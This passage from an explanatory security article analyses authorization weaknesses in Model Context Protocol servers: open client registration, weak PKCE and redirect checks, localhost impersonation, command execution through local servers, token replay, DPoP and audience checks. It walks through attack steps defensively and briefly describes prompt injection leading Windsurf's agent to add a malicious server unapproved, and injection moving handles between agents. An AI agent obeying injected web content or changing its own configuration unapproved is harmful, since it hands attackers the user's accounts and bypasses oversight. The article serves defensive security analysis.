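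The software raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. Most of the 54 false alarms occurred because the software followed at most five redirects and missed checks that a server made later. The researchers report a recall, the share of real flaws that the software finds, of 99.69%, counting one flaw that it missed and a researcher noticed. That figure excludes any flaws that nobody found, including kinds that neither the software nor the researchers were looking for.

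### Registering any address

The commonest flaw, at 114 of the 119 servers, was that the authorization server let an anonymous caller register any redirect URI. If the notes company's authorization server had this flaw, an attack on Dana would go like this:

1. The attacker registers a new client. He gives it the name of Dana's agent and a redirect URI on his own website.
2. The authorization server automatically issues a valid identifier.
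3. The attacker builds a sign-in link with that identifier and sends it to Dana, perhaps with a note that her connection has expired.
4. Dana opens the notes company's genuine sign-in page, reads the name of her agent, and approves.
5. The authorization server sends the code to the registered address, which is the attacker's website. He exchanges the code for an access token to Dana's notes.

PKCE doesn't help here, because the attacker began the sign-in and knows the verifier *v*. A strict comparison of redirect addresses doesn't help either, because the link contains the exact address he registered. Only Dana can stop the attack, by noticing where the code will go.

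One of the affected servers gave AI coding tools access to an application's error-monitoring data. Seven of the nine CVE numbers the team obtained concern open registration.

These 114 cases are better evidence of a weakness in the design than of carelessness by the operators, although an operator can still reduce the risk. Dynamic registration exists to admit clients unknown to the authorization server. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog post from August 2025 explains that MCP relied on it because users choose which server to connect to, usually by pasting in an address, so an agent's maker can't arrange an identifier with every authorization server in advance. A new web-based agent has a redirect URI on its own domain, so an authorization server that accepts only known domains will reject it, while one that accepts any address will admit it.

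For 12 servers, the authorization server accepted identifiers that nobody had registered, so an attacker could skip registration and use the name of a familiar program.

### Missing checks later in the sign-in

At 81 servers, PKCE was optional or could be weakened. Some accepted a sign-in request without the challenge *c*. Others accepted the "plain" method, in which *c* is the same as the verifier *v*, so anyone who reads the request learns the secret.

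Even if the server doesn't require PKCE, PKCE protects Dana's code when her agent sends a proper *c* and the server records it. A thief can exploit the missing check if the client sends no challenge, which MCP forbids, or if he can alter the request before it reaches the authorization server. The client can't easily detect the missing check, because a server can advertise PKCE in its metadata and still accept requests without it.

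On 72 servers, the consent page did not show the redirect URI, which removes Dana's only chance to notice an attack through open registration. The study doesn't report how many servers had both flaws, but 114 of the 119 had one and 72 had the other, so at least 67 must have had both.

For 28 servers, the authorization server did not strictly compare the redirect URI with the registered one. Fifteen accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 had smaller gaps, such as accepting a nonexistent path on the right site or a network address written in an unusual numeric form. An attacker who can substitute their own domain doesn't need to register anything. They can use the real agent's public identifier and change the redirect address in the link.

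Six servers still accepted an authorization code after the client had exchanged it. Codes can remain in a browser's history or a log, so each should work only once. At these servers, a thief who found a used code could exchange it again for his own token, unless PKCE prevented it.

The remaining flaws were rarer. Three servers mishandled `state`, a random value that a client sends with the sign-in request and expects back with the reply. If it is missing or predictable, an attacker can make a client accept the result of a sign-in that the user never started. Twelve servers required PKCE when clients signed in to them but omitted it when they signed in to the service behind them. Seven let an attacker tamper with routing information in that second sign-in, which is a problem for MCP proxies.

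### Two flaws and one account

Zhou and colleagues show how these flaws combine in a server that lets AI tools create, read, change and delete documents in a customer's workspace. The server accepted altered redirect addresses and did not require PKCE.

The attacker starts with an ordinary sign-in link for a real client, replaces the redirect URI with his own address and deletes the PKCE challenge. A user clicks the link, signs in on the real page and approves the request. The authorization server sends the code to the attacker and, because it recorded no challenge, lets him exchange the code for a token without a verifier. The token lets him do everything the user allowed, including deleting documents. The attack requires neither malware on the user's computer nor a stolen password.

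The team says the missing PKCE check let the attacker turn a stolen code into a stolen token. The attack did work that way, but he didn't strictly need that flaw. He wrote the link himself, so he could have included a challenge made from his own verifier and passed the check, as in the attack through open registration. Desktop clients have no secret, so he wouldn't have needed one to exchange the code. Strict redirect matching would have stopped him, but mandatory PKCE alone probably wouldn't have.

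PKCE is still worth enforcing because it protects codes issued in sign-ins that honest clients start, but it can't make up for sending a code to the wrong place.

### Did every server have a flaw?

The study's best-known finding is that each of the 119 servers had at least one flaw, but this doesn't generalize to all remote MCP servers.

The study picked the 119 servers from those that offered open registration, and the most common flaw, about a third of the total, is a form of open registration. The study reports 325 flaws, but its figures for the nine separate flaws add up to 335, and it doesn't explain the difference. At one point it also says that all 1,118 OAuth servers advertise registration and takes this as a sign that developers use it by default, but it had selected those servers because they advertise it. The relevant figure is the 46% of OAuth servers that advertise registration,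 and even that includes some that don't actually offer it.

Excluding duplicates and servers that required no authentication, 699 servers advertised open registration. The team could test 119 of these and confirmed that 114 (96%) let anyone register any address, so at least 16% of the 699 did. The 96% figure applies to all 699 only if the 580 untested servers are like the tested ones. That is doubtful, since 316 of the 580 dropped out because of strict enterprise controls.

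Even setting aside open registration, 102 of the 119 tested servers failed basic checks because they had a PKCE flaw or a consent page that hid the destination. Neither problem follows from how the team chose its sample.

Ordinary OAuth providers have similar flaws. OAuch, a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen that Zhou and colleagues cite, found that 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Weakening PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The two percentages have different bases, so the true gap may be smaller or larger. But thorough testing of nearly any group of OAuth servers finds that most have at least one flaw, so it would have been surprising if MCP servers had done better.

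The main difference MCP makes is the number of unfamiliar clients. An ordinary website offers sign-in through a few providers that its developers chose, while an MCP authorization server may have to deal with any agent that any user installs. Zhou and colleagues also blame how quickly the protocol's rules changed, since many operators seem to have built just enough for clients to connect.

### Closing the gaps in sign-in

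The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules already forbid several of these flaws. Authorization servers must compare redirect URIs exactly with the registered values and clearly display the host name of the redirect address. Clients must use PKCE with the strong method whenever they technically can.

Zhou and colleagues want PKCE checked on the server side as well. An authorization server should reject any request without a challenge and should not accept or advertise the plain method. They also want servers to show the full redirect URI every time.

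Exact matching is the simplest of these fixes and probably the most valuable. It completely fixes the flaw in the 28 servers, but it doesn't stop an attacker who registers his own address, so registration needs a separate fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest that authorization servers accept only redirect addresses that fit an approved pattern, limit how many registrations one network address can make, or ask for proof of which program is registering. These measures help but make registration less open.

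The protocol's maintainers chose to replace dynamic registration, and their objections to it in an August 2025 post are mainly practical. Each installation of an agent registers separately, so the authorization server's database grows without limit, and an administrator may find hundreds of entries for one application. The registration address also lets anonymous callers write to a database, which exposes it to floods of junk requests.

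The Model Context Protocol's proposed replacement for dynamic registration is the client ID metadata document. The protocol's July 2026 version deprecates dynamic registration and directs new implementations to use the metadata document instead.

Metadata documents would make the attack on Dana harder. The attacker can't add his website to the redirect URIs in her agent's file, because he doesn't control the maker's domain. He can publish his own file with the agent's name in it, but the identifier then contains his domain, which the consent page can show. The authorization server could also accept only domains on an approved list, or look more closely at recently created ones.

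A web address is only a clue. Many people don't read addresses, and many attackers buy domains that look legitimate. A server open to any agent also can't simply refuse unfamiliar domains.

The Model Context Protocol sets an order of preference for client registration methods, but attackers can ignore it. An authorization server that supports both the old and new methods is therefore no safer than before until its operator closes or restricts the old one. The twelve-month notice before removal, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as new, helps developers but also keeps open registration in the specification for longer.

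### Addresses on the user's own machine

Metadata documents leave one important gap. A desktop agent usually receives its authorization code at `localhost`, a name that always refers to the computer it is used on, so the address doesn't identify any particular program.

The November 2025 Model Context Protocol authorization page describes the attack. A malicious program on Dana's laptop identifies itself with the address of her agent's genuine metadata document. It listens on a local port and names that port in its redirect URI. Dana sees her agent's real name and approves, and the authorization code goes to the malicious program. The authorization server's checks pass because the metadata document is genuine and comes from a genuine domain.

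Requiring a specific port wouldn't solve this, because the malicious program can occupy that port while the real agent isn't running. Showing the redirect host name doesn't solve it either, because the consent page shows `localhost` for both the real agent and the impostor. The specification recommends an extra warning when a client has only `localhost` addresses, but real desktop agents will trigger it too, and users may soon learn to click past it.

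The attacker has to get a program onto Dana's computer and then get her to approve a sign-in. A program running under her account could often read the agent's stored tokens directly from its files, so the impersonation matters most where that fails, for example if the agent keeps its tokens in protected storage or if Dana has never connected the agent to the notes company.

The maintainers' 2025 post proposes a signed software statement against this attack. The agent's maker runs a service where Dana signs in. The service then issues a short-lived statement, signed with the maker's private key, that confirms the client's identity. The client includes the statement in its request, and the authorization server checks the signature against the maker's public key. A malicious program would have to break into the maker's service or fool its sign-in. The method works with both metadata documents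 and dynamic registration, but it requires every maker of a desktop agent to run such a service.

The post also discusses the possibility that operating systems could vouch for programs themselves. The July 2026 rules allow authorization servers to require additional proof of this sort but do not oblige them to.

### Who answers for local servers?

In April 2026 the security company OX Security published a report about the servers that MCP clients start on their own machine. To start one, the client passes a command, such as "run Python with this file", to the official MCP library, which has the operating system execute it, whatever the command is. If the result isn't an MCP server, the library returns an error, but only after the command has run.

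That is harmless when Dana writes the command herself. Suppose, though, that the notes company built a web page where customers could add their own local servers. A customer could enter any command, and it would run on the company's machine, which holds the storage tokens of all the other customers. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several real applications with this problem. It reports commands run on six live platforms, more than 30 disclosures and ten CVE numbers. Its list of ten entries gives two products the same CVE number, so it contains only nine distinct numbers.

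OX Security calls this a critical flaw at the core of MCP, present in the official libraries for every supported language. It asked Anthropic to change the libraries. Under its proposal, developers would either list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them, or have to turn on a setting whose name marks it as unsafe before they could run arbitrary commands. It argues that one change in the official libraries would reach every project built on them, while tens of thousands of developers can't all be expected to discover the danger themselves.

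Anthropic declined, saying that the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes its statement to OX Security: "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". LangChain, whose software builds on the same library, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security guidance to urge caution with local servers and, by ITPro's account, stressed that developers are responsible for securing the code.

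Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position for the whole project. A client and a local server may run with the same rights, and a malicious local server can already run any code once someone has started it. The policy says, "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." This reasoning fits a laptop on which one person chooses both programs. It fits less well when a web application lets a stranger supply the command that starts the server, because the stranger has no rights on that machine until the application runs the command.

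The individual cases point in different directions:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows that belongs to IBM, accepted new local servers without a login. OX Security found more than 915 copies on the public internet, although LangFlow is designed for local use. This is mostly the application's missing check, made worse by operators who put it online.
- Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers on its settings page, but the system behind the page accepted local ones too. A logged-in user could change the request and run commands. This is a bug in Letta.
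- Flowise, another such tool, knew of the danger and allowed only certain commands. The researchers got around the filter with an option of a permitted command that runs other commands.
- Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, let the agent edit its own list of servers. A prompt injection on a web page could add a malicious server, which started without the user approving the change.

Anthropic's reply relies on user approval, so it is weakest for Windsurf, where no approval took place. OX Security also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says that of these tools, only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. Even that attack, as OX Security describes it, starts with the victim visiting a malicious site and copying a prompt. The report does little to weaken Anthropic's point about user approval for the other tools.

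The Flowise case is a problem for both Anthropic and OX Security. Flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* argues that it refutes Anthropic's position, because a developer who accepted the responsibility still failed. But Flowise's filter also resembled OX Security's first proposal. A list of permitted commands is safe only if it also specifies the allowed options. An official list that named only the programs would have failed in the same way.

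OX Security counts more than 150 million downloads and over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable. Downloads include automated builds, and most programs that use the library never take a command from an outsider, so the first two figures measure how widely people use MCP rather than how many systems are vulnerable.

The security company ARMO accepts the research but objects to singling out MCP, because code editors, package managers and version-control tools have run commands from configuration files for years. That is true, but it is a reason to be careful with all of these tools, and it doesn't make the same feature safe on a public web page.

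Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question. Starting a program is what the library is for, and Letta and LangFlow could have refused outsiders' commands without any change to MCP. OX Security has a point about defaults, though its larger claims tend to obscure it. A setting that developers must switch on deliberately would take little effort and might have made some of these developers stop and think. It wouldn't have stopped a determined developer or fixed Flowise's filter. But Smithery's servers suggest that defaults can make a large difference, since their developers got authentication without asking for it.

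## Token replay

Token replay is the reuse of a valid token by someone, or in a place, it was not meant for. Even when an operator sets up the sign-in carefully, Dana's agent usually ends up holding a bearer token, and a copy of that token works as well as the original.

To replay a token, an attacker needs a copy of it, but it doesn't matter how he got it. He may have stolen it from a file, Dana may have pasted it into a support ticket, or the operator of her transcription tool may have received it in an ordinary tool call. The copied token already has a genuine signature, which a forger couldn't produce.

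Honest clients also reuse tokens and repeat requests. Dana's agent presents the same access token with every call for an hour, as intended. It may also send the same call twice. Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, a broken connection loses the request in progress, and the client has to send it again under a new request ID. If the notes server had already added a line to Dana's note when the connection broke, the retry adds it a second time, which is a nuisance but doesn't give anyone a permission they didn't have.

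A server therefore can't detect a replay by checking whether a token has been used before. It would have to identify the sender, and a bearer token contains no evidence of who is sending it. Replayed authorization codes are easier to detect because each code should work only once, although Zhou and colleagues found six servers that accepted a used code.

### An attack from 1981

Cryptographers dealt with replay long before OAuth. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers, A and B, agree on a secret key with the help of a trusted server S. Each already shares a long-term key with S (Kas for A, Kbs for B). If {X}K means "X encrypted with the key K", the messages are:

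```
1. A → S:  A, B, Na
2. S → A:  {Na, B, Kab, {Kab, A}Kbs}Kas
3. A → B:  {Kab, A}Kbs
4. B → A:  {Nb}Kab
5. A → B:  {Nb − 1}Kab
```

Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that each computer uses once. Message 2 gives A the new key Kab and a sealed package for B. A forwards the package as message 3. In messages 4 and 5, B checks that the sender knows Kab.

Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out in 1981 that B cannot tell how old the package is. If an attacker recorded message 3 last year and has since obtained that session's key, he can send message 3 again. B opens the package, finds Kab and A's name, and sends a challenge encrypted with Kab. The attacker has Kab, so he answers correctly, and B mistakes him for A.

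Their repair was to have S put the time, T, into the package. B accepts it only if

|clock − T| < Δt₁ + Δt₂

where Δt₁ allows for the difference between the two clocks and Δt₂ for the time the messages take to arrive. This limits the attack without quite ending it. A protocol catalogue at LSV, a French computer science laboratory, records an attack that Gavin Lowe described in 1997. The attacker sends message 3 again at once, while T is still recent, and B believes that A wants a second session. The attacker doesn't learn the key, but B has accepted one message twice.

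B can close that window by issuing a fresh nonce and waiting for an answer, which requires an extra exchange of messages, or by remembering every message it has accepted until the time limit rules it out, which requires storage. Timestamps use fewer resources, and by 1993 most production sign-in services used them, including Kerberos, which many organizations run on their internal networks. *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* (Neuman and Stubblebine, 1993) discusses the concerns this had raised and argues that timestamps are necessary when a user authenticates many times without returning to a central service each time. An agent that makes hundreds of calls with one token also authenticates this way.

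### How long a copy works

A bearer token's expiry time is a timestamp in Denning and Sacco's sense, but the token often stays valid for an hour. The server can't invalidate it after one use, because the client needs it again a few seconds later. Apart from expiry, nothing in the token limits a thief who uses it at the service it was issued for.

Suppose a token lasts *L* = 60 minutes and someone copies it at a random moment. The time left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, so the average is *L*/2 = 30 minutes. At forty searches a minute, that is enough for 1,200 searches of Dana's notes. If the thief needs *d* minutes before he can use the copy, his average usable time is

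(*L* − *d*)² / 2*L*

which comes to about 21 minutes for a delay of ten minutes, 7.5 minutes for a delay of half an hour, and nothing for a delay of an hour or more. Somebody who gets a month-old log file therefore finds only dead tokens.

A malicious server receives the token with the client's first call, often seconds after it is issued, and can use it for nearly all of its one-hour lifetime. A thief with lasting access to Dana's laptop can copy each new token as it arrives, so expiry does little to stop the thief.

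A static API key works until someone replaces it, and many people never do. If Dana replaces hers once a year, a copy made at a random moment works for another six months on average, 8,760 times as long as the copy of the one-hour token.

Cutting the lifetime of access tokens from an hour to five minutes would reduce the average time a stolen token stays usable to two and a half minutes. But the client would have to refresh twelve times as often, and the refresh token would become more valuable to steal than the access token. According to the IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, refresh tokens attract attackers because they represent all the access the user granted to the client.

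### How rotation reveals a thief

MCP requires refresh-token rotation for public clients, but rotation reveals a theft only if the server records which tokens descend from the same sign-in. Suppose Dana signs in at 09:00, and her agent receives a one-hour access token and a refresh token, R1. A thief copies R1 at 09:20.

If the thief waits, the agent refreshes first, at 10:00, and receives R2 in exchange for R1. When the thief later presents R1, the server detects that it has already been retired. The server can't determine which party is the thief, so it cancels R2 as well. The thief gets no new tokens, and Dana has to sign in again.

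The thief gets longer access if he uses R1 before Dana's agent does. At 09:20 he exchanges it for a new access token and R2, and nothing about the request looks suspicious. At 09:59 he refreshes again and gets an access token that expires at 10:59. At 10:00 Dana's agent presents R1, and the authorization server detects the reuse and cancels the thief's latest refresh token. If the notes server only checks signatures, his access token still works until 10:59, giving him 99 minutes in total. Had he copied R1 immediately after the sign-in, he could have had almost two hours, nearly twice the lifetime of an access token. If the notes server instead checks with the authorization server that each token is still active, the authorization server can cut off his access at once.

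That limit depends on the agent coming back. If Dana closes her laptop for three weeks, the thief can keep refreshing the whole time. The IETF recommends that unused refresh tokens expire after a while, but his refreshing counts as use. A maximum age for the whole sign-in would stop him, though Dana would have to sign in again at regular intervals.

Rotation also produces false alarms. The server may retire R1 and send R2 just as Dana's connection drops. Her agent then tries R1 again, which looks exactly like theft. An operator can keep accepting R1 for a short grace period, but a thief can use R1 during that period too.

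Unlike Dana's laptop, the notes company has its own client credential, which it must use to authenticate to the storage service whenever it refreshes a token, so a thief who copies only the refresh tokens from its database can't use them.

### Binding a token to a certificate

Token rotation exposes a thief after they have gained access. A sender-constrained token works only with proof of the rightful client's private key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

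The older of the two common methods uses TLS, the encryption beneath HTTPS. Normally only the server shows a certificate, a file that contains its public key. In mutual TLS the client shows one as well. As Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, specify it, the method works like this:

1. The client connects to the authorization server, presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
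2. The authorization server issues an access token containing a SHA-256 hash of the certificate, in a claim called `cnf` (for "confirmation").
3. The client connects to the notes server with the same certificate and proves again that it holds the key.
4. The notes server hashes the certificate and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it answers with status 401.

Each copy of a desktop agent can create its own self-signed certificate. The certificate shows that the program using the token is the one that obtained it, but doesn't establish who the client is.

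The timing is awkward because the server has to ask for a certificate while the connection is being set up, before it receives the token and can tell whether a certificate is necessary. Campbell and colleagues expect operators to demand certificates for everything at an address or to set up a separate address for requests that need them. Many companies also end the encryption at a proxy in front of the server, and that proxy must then pass the certificate on and remove any forged copy that a caller put in the headers. These arrangements are manageable between the notes company and the storage service, but harder for an agent that connects to whatever address Dana pastes in.

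### A signed proof with every request

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth standard since September 2023, moves the proof into the HTTP request. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, have the client generate a pair of keys and attach a small signed message, the proof, to each request. The proof is a JSON Web Token with these fields:

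| Field | Meaning | In a search by Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| `typ` | kind of token | `dpop+jwt` |
| `alg` | signature algorithm | `ES256` |
| `jwk` | the client's public key | the agent's public key |
| `jti` | random identifier, new for each proof | `q8Zt...` |
| `htm` | HTTP method | `POST` |
| `htu` | address, without any query | `https://notes.example/mcp` |
| `iat` | time of creation | 09:10:00 |
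| `ath` | SHA-256 hash of the access token | hash of Dana's token |
| `nonce` | value from the server, if it has supplied one | none |

The agent sends its first proof, which has no `ath`, when it exchanges the authorization code. The authorization server then puts a hash of the public key into the access token's `cnf` claim. With each tool call, the agent sends the token and a fresh proof. The notes server must confirm the following, and the standard allows any order:

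1. The request has no more than one DPoP header.
2. The header contains a single, well-formed token.
3. The required fields are all present.
4. `typ` is `dpop+jwt`.
5. `alg` names a registered public-key signature algorithm that the server accepts.
6. The signature matches the public key in `jwk`.
7. `jwk` doesn't contain a private key.
8. `htm` matches the request's method.
9. `htu` matches the request's address.
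10. If the server supplied a nonce, `nonce` matches it.
11. The creation time is within an acceptable window.
12. `ath` matches the access token in the request, and the key in `jwk` is the one whose hash the token contains.

Suppose a log file records the agent's entire 09:10:00 request, including the token and the proof, and a thief reads it. The notes server accepts proofs up to sixty seconds old.

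| What the thief sends | What happens |
|---|---|
| The token and the copied proof, at 09:40 | Check 11 fails, since the proof is half an hour old |
| The token alone, as an ordinary bearer token | The server must refuse it, because the token is bound to a key |
| The token and a new proof, made with his own keys | Checks 1 to 11 pass, and check 12 fails because the key is the wrong one |
| A new proof that contains the agent's public key but his own signature | Check 6 fails |
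| The token and the copied proof, at 09:10:20 | All twelve checks pass |

The last attempt succeeds unless the server also records the `jti` values it has seen and refuses duplicates. The standard leaves this to the server, and Fett and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be feasible when several machines serve one address without sharing those records. That is a common way to run an MCP server, and the July 2026 version of MCP makes it easier by letting any machine handle any request.

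MCP also widens the gap because every tool call is a `POST` to the same address. A proof covers the method and the address but not the body or the other headers. On a conventional website, requests to read and delete a file usually differ in method, address or both. In MCP, a thief who is quick enough could attach the proof from a search to any other tool call the token permits. The thief would still have to get past the encrypted connection or read the log within seconds.

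The proof reuses the defences from 1981. `iat` is a timestamp, `jti` is a single-use number, and `nonce` lets the server issue a challenge. The challenge matters because the client chooses `iat`. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs future-dated proofs on an office computer and can then use them at home without the key. An unpredictable nonce from the server prevents this. Without one, `ath` still ties each proof to an existing access token. A thief with a refresh token and future-dated proofs could obtain a new access token but couldn't use it, because he couldn't have signed its hash in advance.

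An optional parameter, `dpop_jkt`, extends the binding to the authorization code by putting the hash of the client's key into the sign-in request. If the client and the real service had both used it, it should have stopped the theft of user sign-ins through the Python library's September flaw. In that attack, the client itself opened the genuine sign-in page, so the service would have tied the code to the client's key, and the attacker couldn't have exchanged it. The parameter would not stop a mix-up attack in which the attacker's server writes the request to the honest service, because the attacker could insert the hash of his own key.

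### When the key is in the wrong hands, or the right ones

If the agent keeps its private key in a plain file beside its tokens, a thief can copy both. A hardware security chip or an operating system's protected storage can sign with a key without releasing it, so the key stays on the machine. Malware running under Dana's account may still be able to request signatures while the laptop is on. Fett and colleagues add that hostile code inside a web-based client can silently start a new sign-in and bind the resulting tokens to its own key, after which it no longer needs the victim's machine.

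WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), from a company that sells sign-in software, calls theft of DPoP-bound tokens "a non-event". That is fair for a token found in an old log. Against malware, the main benefit is that the attacker can't use the access from another machine, and even that holds only if the key is well protected and the server uses nonces.

Neither method helps against a prompt injection, because Dana's agent signs the proof for the injected request with its own key, so every check passes.

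### Support in MCP

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's authorization security page does not mention DPoP or mutual TLS, and the change list for that version adds neither. *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), a blog post by the network-security company Tigera, describes the release's six authorization changes, none of which binds a token to a key. MCP does refer implementers to OAuth's general security advice, where the IETF says authorization servers should issue sender-constrained tokens. Operators who read only the MCP pages could miss that recommendation.

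Some developers want to add proof of possession to MCP. *feat(auth): add unified auth protocol discovery and optional DPoP support* (nypdmax, February 2026) proposes code for the official Python library on GitHub. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes packing the credential and the proof into one inseparable envelope that would also work outside HTTP, with MCP as a named use. It is an individual draft by an eBay engineer and has no official standing.

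It is unclear whether any widely used agent application supports either method as of late 2026. An application can follow MCP fully without them, so a notes company that insisted on DPoP would risk shutting out many of its customers' agents. It could offer DPoP to clients that ask and issue bearer tokens to the rest, but the rest would be as exposed as before. Clients must also check which type of token they receive. A server that does not support DPoP will probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token, and Dana would get no warning that the protection was missing.

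DPoP would do little for local servers. It relies on an HTTP header, so it does not protect the link between the agent and a local server, and the API keys that many such servers use don't come from an authorization server that could bind them to a cryptographic key.

### Session identifiers and state handles

Attackers can replay session identifiers as well as access tokens. Until the protocol's July 2026 revision, an MCP server could give each client a session identifier, which the client returned in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of every later request. The server used it to look up what it had stored about the conversation. If a server also treated the identifier as proof of who was calling, anyone who copied it could take over the user's session.

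The July version removed these sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a state handle, such as the number of a shopping cart or an export job, and returns it in a tool's result. The agent passes the handle back as an ordinary argument. *MCP 2026-07-28 Goes Stateless* (2026), by the code-scanning software vendor Hyrax, warns that developers who delete their session code may also delete the token check that depended on it. Checking the token only when the session opened was never enough, since MCP already required it with every request, but a server that relied on that check would no longer check tokens at all.

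Suppose Dana asks the notes server to export a year of notes, and it returns the handle `export-1042`. Another customer, signed in to his own account, guesses the number and requests the result. If the server looks up the job by its handle alone, he receives Dana's notes. The Model Context Protocol security page calls this state handle hijacking. Servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and they should store each handle with the user ID from the verified token. Dana's job is then stored as `user-4471:export-1042`, and the other customer's request fails because it looks up `user-5120:export-1042`, which doesn't exist.

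Backslash Security points out that the old identifier traveled in a header, while the handle is part of the conversation, where the model reads it. A handle can therefore leak through a saved chat, a prompt injection or another tool connected to the same agent. The company's claim that anyone with the handle can now gain access is true only of servers that don't check the caller.

Possession of a string can reasonably count as proof of identity when an authorization server issued it for that purpose after a sign-in and everyone involved keeps it secret. A bearer token is meant to meet these conditions, and a key in protected storage meets them better. A state handle does not meet them, because it names a piece of work and the protocol deliberately puts it where other parties may see it.

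About 40% of the remote servers Zhou and colleagues measured required no sign-in. Such a server has no user to attach the handle to, so the handle itself is the only barrier. With 128 random bits and a million handles in use, a single guess has about a 3 × 10⁻³³ chance of succeeding, so guessing is hopeless. Once a handle has leaked, its randomness no longer helps, and only its expiry limits the damage.

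Binding to the user also can't distinguish between two agents that work for the same person. Tigera notes that two hundred agents behind one application share a single client identity. If an attacker uses prompt injection to move the export handle from one of Dana's agents to another, the notes server's check still succeeds because both agents call as Dana.

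## Tokens accepted by the wrong service

A copied token can also work at a service it wasn't intended for. A server prevents this by checking that the token's audience, the `aud` claim, is its own address. Checking the scope isn't a substitute, because scope values such as `email` or `channels:read` describe the kind of access but not where it applies, as Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig point out in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*.

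Developers mishandle token audiences in two ways, and people often call both token passthrough. A server may accept a token issued for another service, or it may forward its client's token to a downstream service.

### Accepting another service's token

Dana's agent also holds a token for the free transcription tool. Suppose the tool and the notes company use the same sign-in provider, so the same key signs the tokens for both and Dana has the same user number at each. If the notes server checks a token's signature and expiry time but not its audience, the tool's operator can send Dana's transcription token to the notes server and read her notes. He doesn't have to steal the token, because her agent sends it to him with every call.

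Scope checks might stop an attacker by luck. If he sends a transcription token to the notes server, the request fails when the server requires `notes:read` and the token contains only `audio:read`, but succeeds when both services call their permission `read`.

Dana loses her privacy, and the notes company is held responsible. The notes server's log shows her user number and, from the `azp` claim, her agent's identifier. Both are genuine, and only the network address suggests that someone else made the request, so an investigator would probably conclude that Dana's own agent read the notes.

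If the notes company ran an authorization server only for this MCP server, skipping the audience check would do no harm, because the signature check would already reject every token issued for another service. That protection ends, perhaps without anyone noticing, when the company puts a second service behind the same sign-in.

### Forwarding the client's token

This time the notes server checks Dana's token properly, finds its own address in `aud`, and then needs a file from the storage service. It should use a separate storage token, but it copies Dana's token into its own request instead. This is token passthrough in the strict sense, and the request succeeds only if the storage service accepts a token meant for the notes server.

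Glama's *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance* (2025) is the design record for an MCP server that connects agents to Nextcloud, a file-storage program that organizations can host themselves. It describes how the server passed tokens intended for itself straight to Nextcloud. The developers classed this as a critical vulnerability and replaced the design.

The notes server could also ask Dana's agent for a token whose audience is the storage service, then forward it. In that case, the notes server accepts a token meant for another service. When a token has a single audience, passthrough requires one of the two services to skip the audience check.

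The storage service now has the misleading log, which records Dana's agent as the caller even though the agent never contacted the service. The log may not mention the notes company at all. If an attacker broke into the notes server and used the tokens passing through it, the storage company's staff would start by investigating Dana's laptop.

### How a token gets its audience

The audience check depends on three parties, each of which has to do its part:

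1. The client names its target, in Dana's case with `resource=https://notes.example/mcp`. The parameter comes from RFC 8707, the standard by Campbell and his co-authors.
2. The authorization server writes that target into the token as the audience. It can also refuse the request with the error `invalid_target`, for example because it doesn't know the service.
3. The notes server looks for its own address in the audience and answers with status 401 if the address is missing.

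The first step protects users from look-alike servers, a case that den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* uses to explain the `resource` parameter. Suppose Dana searches for her notes company's MCP server and pastes in the address of a convincing copy. The copy's metadata file lists the notes company's real authorization server, so Dana signs in on the real page and the issuer checks pass. Without the `resource` parameter, her agent would receive a token that works at the real notes server and send it to the copy. With the parameter, the agent names the copy's address, and the authorization server either refuses or issues a token for the copy, which the real notes server will reject.

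This works only if the client names the address it is contacting, so Campbell and colleagues recommend that the `resource` value be the service's real network location. If the value is an abstract name, the client has to find out some other way who may use that name.

The comparison can also fail for trivial reasons, such as a final slash. `https://notes.example` and `https://notes.example/` are both valid, and Model Context Protocol's authorization page recommends the form without the slash. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), which classifies problems that users and developers have reported, lists audience mismatches as a security fault. In one example, a mismatched claim stopped a server from handling requests. A developer in a hurry might respond by removing the check.

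### The weak link

The client must send the `resource` parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, and the MCP server must check the token's audience. The authorization server connects the two by restricting the token to the named resource, but RFC 8707 says only that it "SHOULD" do so. Model Context Protocol's page on authorization security says that the binding works "when the Authorization Server supports the capability".

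Many operators don't write their own authorization server. If the notes company uses its corporate sign-in product, and that product ignores `resource`, every token may have the same general audience or none. The notes server can then either reject every token or accept tokens it can't distinguish from tokens meant for the company's other services.

The client can't detect the problem either. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026), a draft posted at the IETF, lists several ways an authorization server may handle the `resource` parameter, such as replacing the requested target with one from its own policy. In each case the client receives a token and may wrongly assume that it is for the service it named. The draft proposes that the authorization server return the `resource` value with the token. This is sensible, but it would help only with authorization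 servers that already support the parameter well enough to report on it, and the draft has no official standing.

The specification requires a server to check that a token's audience includes it "or otherwise verify" that it is the intended recipient. A company with a separate authorization server for each MCP server could probably meet this requirement by checking the token's signature alone.

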